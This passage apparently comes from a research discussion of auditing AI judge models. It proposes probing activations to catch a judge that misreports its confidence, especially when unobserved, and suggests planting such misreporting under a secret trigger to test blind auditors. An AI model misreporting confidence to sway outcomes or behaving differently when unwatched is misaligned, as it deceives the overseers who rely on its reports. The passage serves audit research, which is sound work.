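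A team could also compare the judge's stated confidence with the output of a probe on its activations, trained on labelled verdicts. A gap is common in honest but poorly calibrated models. A gap would be more worrying if it appeared mainly when a false report helped the judge's preferred answer win or when the judge had reason to believe that nobody would check.

The most direct test of the audit would be to train a judge to misreport its confidence under a secret condition, then have auditors who don't know the condition run the usual checks. If they rarely find the fault, a clean audit of another judge is weak evidence that it reports its confidence honestly.
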